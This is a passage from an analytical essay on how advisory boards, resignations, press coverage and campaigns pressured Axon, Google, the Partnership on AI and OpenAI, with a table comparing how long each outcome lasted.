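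Many news organisations also refuse copy approval, meaning that the subject of a story can't approve the text before publication, though they do read back quotations and check facts. Evaluators can't adopt this rule in full, because they hold secrets that a reporter usually doesn't, and a lab can fairly ask to check the text for them. They could adopt part of it by sending the lab only the passages that contain non-public information and withholding their overall judgement until publication. The lab could then protect its secrets without being able to dispute the judgement beforehand. This works less well when the judgement itself reveals a secret, as an estimate of research speed might.

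Reporting refusals would be the easiest journalistic habit for advisors to adopt. At the end of its interview with Hao, NPR (2025) told listeners that Altman had not given her an interview for the book and that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated something similar for their assessments. Members of advisory councils could also say which questions the company declined to answer, unless their agreement forbids it. Candidates can ask about such restrictions before joining.

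## Resignation and public pressure

Reporters can publish what a company wants to keep private, but they can't make it change its decisions. Researchers can rarely compare the effects of inside advice and outside pressure at one company. Axon, though not an AI lab, comes close to allowing this comparison because the same advisors first persuaded it from inside and later resigned in public.

### Axon's ethics board

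Axon makes Taser stun guns and dominates the American market for police body cameras. In April 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Before the board had met, more than 40 groups objected to Axon's interest in adding face recognition to its cameras, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. One of them, the privacy group EPIC (2018), published the coalition's letter urging the board to stop Axon from adding it.

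After a year's work, Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. The board called on Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made a narrower statement, saying Axon would not be "commercializing" such products on its cameras "at this time", Complex reported.

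The board was only part of the reason Axon held back. An Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, says that the board led Axon to drop face recognition temporarily, and that a backlash from civil liberties advocates also helped. Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, held back from face recognition too. But Axon announced its decision about a year before Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of face recognition to American police during the mass protests of June 2020. The board probably got Axon to hold off earlier than it otherwise would have.

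The commitment lasted six years. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. In Smith (2025), *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive described the 2019 decision as a pause and summed it up as "not yet". He also said Axon had continued laboratory research during that time. This appears to conflict with its promise not to develop face-matching products, unless research doesn't count as development. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had not obtained the necessary approval, according to Biometric Update.

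The board's other big dispute concerned Project ION, a plan for Taser-carrying drones that police would use when they might otherwise fire a gun. The members studied it for more than a year and in spring 2022 voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Record in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that the meeting was "easily our most fraught ever", because all members could see the case for the drone. Police officers on the board described shootings in which it might have saved a life. But some members did not trust America's 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, to use it well.

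A few weeks later there were mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan to station drones in schools and public places and link them to constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the members, as the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. On 6 June nine members announced their resignations and Axon halted the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

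News reports disagree on whether the board had 12 or 13 members, and the Associated Press later implied that eight had left, but the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists nine names. They include Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Mecole Jordan-McBride, a Chicago community organiser who had voted for the pilot. The nine wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, and they had stayed. In June, Axon broke its commitment to consult them, and they resigned.

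Public anger also helped to stop the project. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked both the people who had protested on social media and the nine board members who resigned, one of whom was an EFF lawyer.

The change of mind behind the halt didn't last long. By January 2023 Axon was discussing drones in schools again at a conference, although it described them as an idea and not a product. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it had no armed drone for sale but was still exploring the concept. It has since moved much further into unarmed police drones. In November 2026 it agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, a deal worth $1.2 billion according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026).

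### Google's council and its staff

On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The council was to meet four times that year and publish a report, but it never got as far as giving advice. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, had said that it would have no veto over projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest" (MIT Technology Review, 2019, *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy*).

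Two of the eight members drew immediate objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google had recently faced a staff revolt over its work analysing drone footage for the US military. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. Google employees launched a petition to remove James, arguing that the company's idea of ethics "values proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people affected (Common Dreams, 2019). The petition gathered almost 2,500 signatures. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

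The signatories had asked Google to remove one member, and it scrapped the whole council. They had not asked for a change to any product, and Google announced none. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the council's eight members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was going to spend its whole first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She thought that everyone would be less safe without that meeting, especially members of the communities the protesters were defending. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James complained that Google had given in to a "rage mob" and that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

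The council might have improved the policy, as Bryson said, but the loss was probably small. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the direction of research or products. The magazine had asked a dozen experts what went wrong. Others faulted Google for not explaining how it had picked the members, and Ellen Pao, a campaigner for diversity in technology, faulted it for not telling members whom they would be working with.

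Luciano Floridi had not known either. He agreed that inviting James was a mistake but stayed on, writing that he was "not convinced that resigning before even trying" was the best course, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). When he had threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group, he had a draft to bargain over. Google's council had not yet produced anything, so resigning would mostly have been an objection to its membership.

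### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Big technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits and human rights or civic groups. The digital rights organisation Access Now joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and left about a year later, in October 2020.

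In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons for leaving. It thought civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society regularly, and it wanted outright bans on uses such as mass face recognition, which the Partnership would not support. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now had also sat on the EU expert group that dropped the term "red lines", so the organisation had already seen one body with mixed membership decline to rule out uses of AI.

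Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their engagement. She mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies. She may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check her claim, and Access Now, a former member, had seen no such change.

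It is hard to point to anything a company did in response to the resignation. Access Now left alone, and it objected to how the Partnership worked in general, which no company could fix by reversing a decision. Membership had not stopped the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF, which also belonged at the time, from leading or supporting bans on face recognition in cities, states or Congress. Access Now mostly argued that governments were becoming more open to bans and that it wanted to spend its time working on those.

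### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 critics with no access to OpenAI, helped by former employees, forced it to back down over its exit agreement in about a week. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

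Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause threatening to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. The next week Vox published leaked documents containing the threat, signed by Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Quartz.

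OpenAI could not dispute the facts once the press had published its executives' signatures. It also had to consider its current employees, who would face the same terms when they left and whom competitors were eager to hire. Official pressure came later, when whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission that July to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August the Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with the same concern.

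None of this would have happened without insiders. Somebody gave Vox the documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, had refused to sign the agreement and was prepared to lose his shares. Another former employee, Jacob Hilton, had said nothing about the agreement for more than a year. The day after OpenAI's retreat, he wrote that he had signed it "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", as Fortune (2024) reported.

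The change made it easier for former staff to speak later. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about what he knew about the exit agreements, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which gave him a possible conflict of interest. Former staff who are free to speak may still stay silent. Paul Christiano, for example, did not discuss his own agreement publicly until critics pressed him about it in 2026.

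### The restructuring campaign and the subpoenas

Musk's suit was one part of a wider fight over OpenAI's structure. In December 2024 the company proposed a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Charities and unions petitioned California's attorney general, and in April 2025 a group that included former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

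The attorneys general, who could block the plan, probably mattered more than any petition or the advice of OpenAI's nonprofit commission. But the campaigners gave the attorneys general legal arguments and evidence, and made it politically risky to approve the plan without close scrutiny.

The campaigners kept going because the revised plan would still remove the cap on investors' returns. In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts that questioned the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). In October the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead with conditions, which included the safety committee's power to halt a release. The campaigners had won on control, at least formally, but failed to keep the cap on returns. Those gains have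 held for more than a year, and OpenAI can't drop them as easily as Axon dropped its pause, because it would have to deal with the attorney general first.

While defending itself against Musk's suit in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding records about their funding and any links to Musk. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve one. He said OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers afterwards refused to cover his group.

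OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had backed Musk in court and that it was fair to ask who was paying for the campaign. Musk is a billionaire competitor who is suing OpenAI, so the company does have a legitimate interest in whether he funds its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both said he didn't fund them. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because the bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

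Outside critics have no access to lose, but legal disputes can take months of their work and a lot of money, which is much harder on a small nonprofit than on a large company. The legal protection that evaluators are asking for wouldn't help groups like Encode, because they campaign about the labs and don't test their models.

### When leaving works

| Case | Who applied the pressure | What the company did | How long it lasted |
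|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition, 2019 | The ethics board, after a public letter to it from outside groups | Agreed not to put it on body cameras | Six years |
| Axon, armed drones, 2022 | Nine advisors who resigned, and public protest | Halted the project within days | About seven months before it promoted the idea again; no product on sale by September 2023 |
| Google's council, 2019 | Almost 2,500 signatories, mostly staff | Ended the council | Permanently |
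| Partnership on AI, 2020 | One member organisation that left | Nothing visible | – |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | A reporter with leaked documents | Released most former staff | No sign of a reversal by December 2026 |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Nonprofits, former staff and two attorneys general | Kept formal nonprofit control | Still in force |

Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the table omits people who left an advisory role quietly. Still, the differences between the cases make sense. The Axon members could name the decision they objected to and the promise that Smith had broken, while Access Now had no comparable promise to cite. The number of people objecting also seems to matter. Google kept its council going after the economist Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat, and ended it several days later, after thousands of its employees had objected.

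Press attention can stop a company quickly, but it fades. Axon's staff did not revolt and no regulator stepped in, so Smith could return to the idea once the headlines had passed. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company give up armed drones, but Axon argued against the proposal. By contrast, in 2024 OpenAI had to satisfy employees it could not easily replace, and in 2025 it had to satisfy officials with legal power over it. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

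No member of a frontier lab's advisory council appears to have resigned in public protest in 2025 or 2026. Larry Summers left OpenAI's board in November 2025, but he left over his published emails with Jeffrey Epstein, not the company's decisions. In January 2026, OpenAI told its well-being council that it would go ahead with adult mode despite the members' objections, which put them in a similar position to Axon's advisors. They stayed on the council, and the leak to a newspaper produced many of the headlines that a mass resignation would have. But a company that suspects its advisors of leaking will probably tell them less next time.

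Threatening to resign can be more useful than resigning, because an advisor can only resign once. The threat has to be believable, though, and a member whose reputation the company hardly needs has little leverage. A psychologist on a panel of eight, for example, would do better to agree with colleagues beforehand on what would make them all resign.

### What goes with the people who leave

The nine Axon members wrote in their resignation statement that being on the board had given them "an unparalleled view" of what companies like Axon were thinking of making next, and had allowed them to warn the public and legislators. In September 2022 Axon set up a new council under one of its own executives, but a year later The Markup found no public reports from it on Axon's website. The company would not make the council's members available for interviews, and the old board's reports had also disappeared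 from the site.

Axon eventually disbanded its board even though some members had stayed. This weakens Floridi's argument that advisors should stay and try, which holds only if the company keeps bringing them decisions. Smith had already announced his largest plan without the board.

Former advisors can remain informed critics until their knowledge goes out of date. In January 2023, advisors who had left Axon published a report drawn from their long study of Project ION. It recommended that a human always decide whether a drone uses force, and that local lawmakers approve any use. When the Edmonton trial began almost three years later, Friedman was asking Axon to publish its tests of face recognition, because he had no other way to see whether the technology had improved since his board rejected it. A former AI lab advisor's knowledge would go out of date much sooner, since labs replace their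 models every few months.

Critics who never had access to the labs rely on people who did. Vox needed the leaked exit documents, the two watchdog groups used insiders' accounts, and former employees supplied much of the testimony against OpenAI's restructuring. Helen Toner, who lost her OpenAI board seat along with Tasha McCauley in 2023, publicly revealed the next year what the directors had not been told about ChatGPT. If every careful person refused to work with the labs, outside campaigns would lose many of their best sources. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could have a similar effect if the remaining staff decide that talking to outsiders is too risky.
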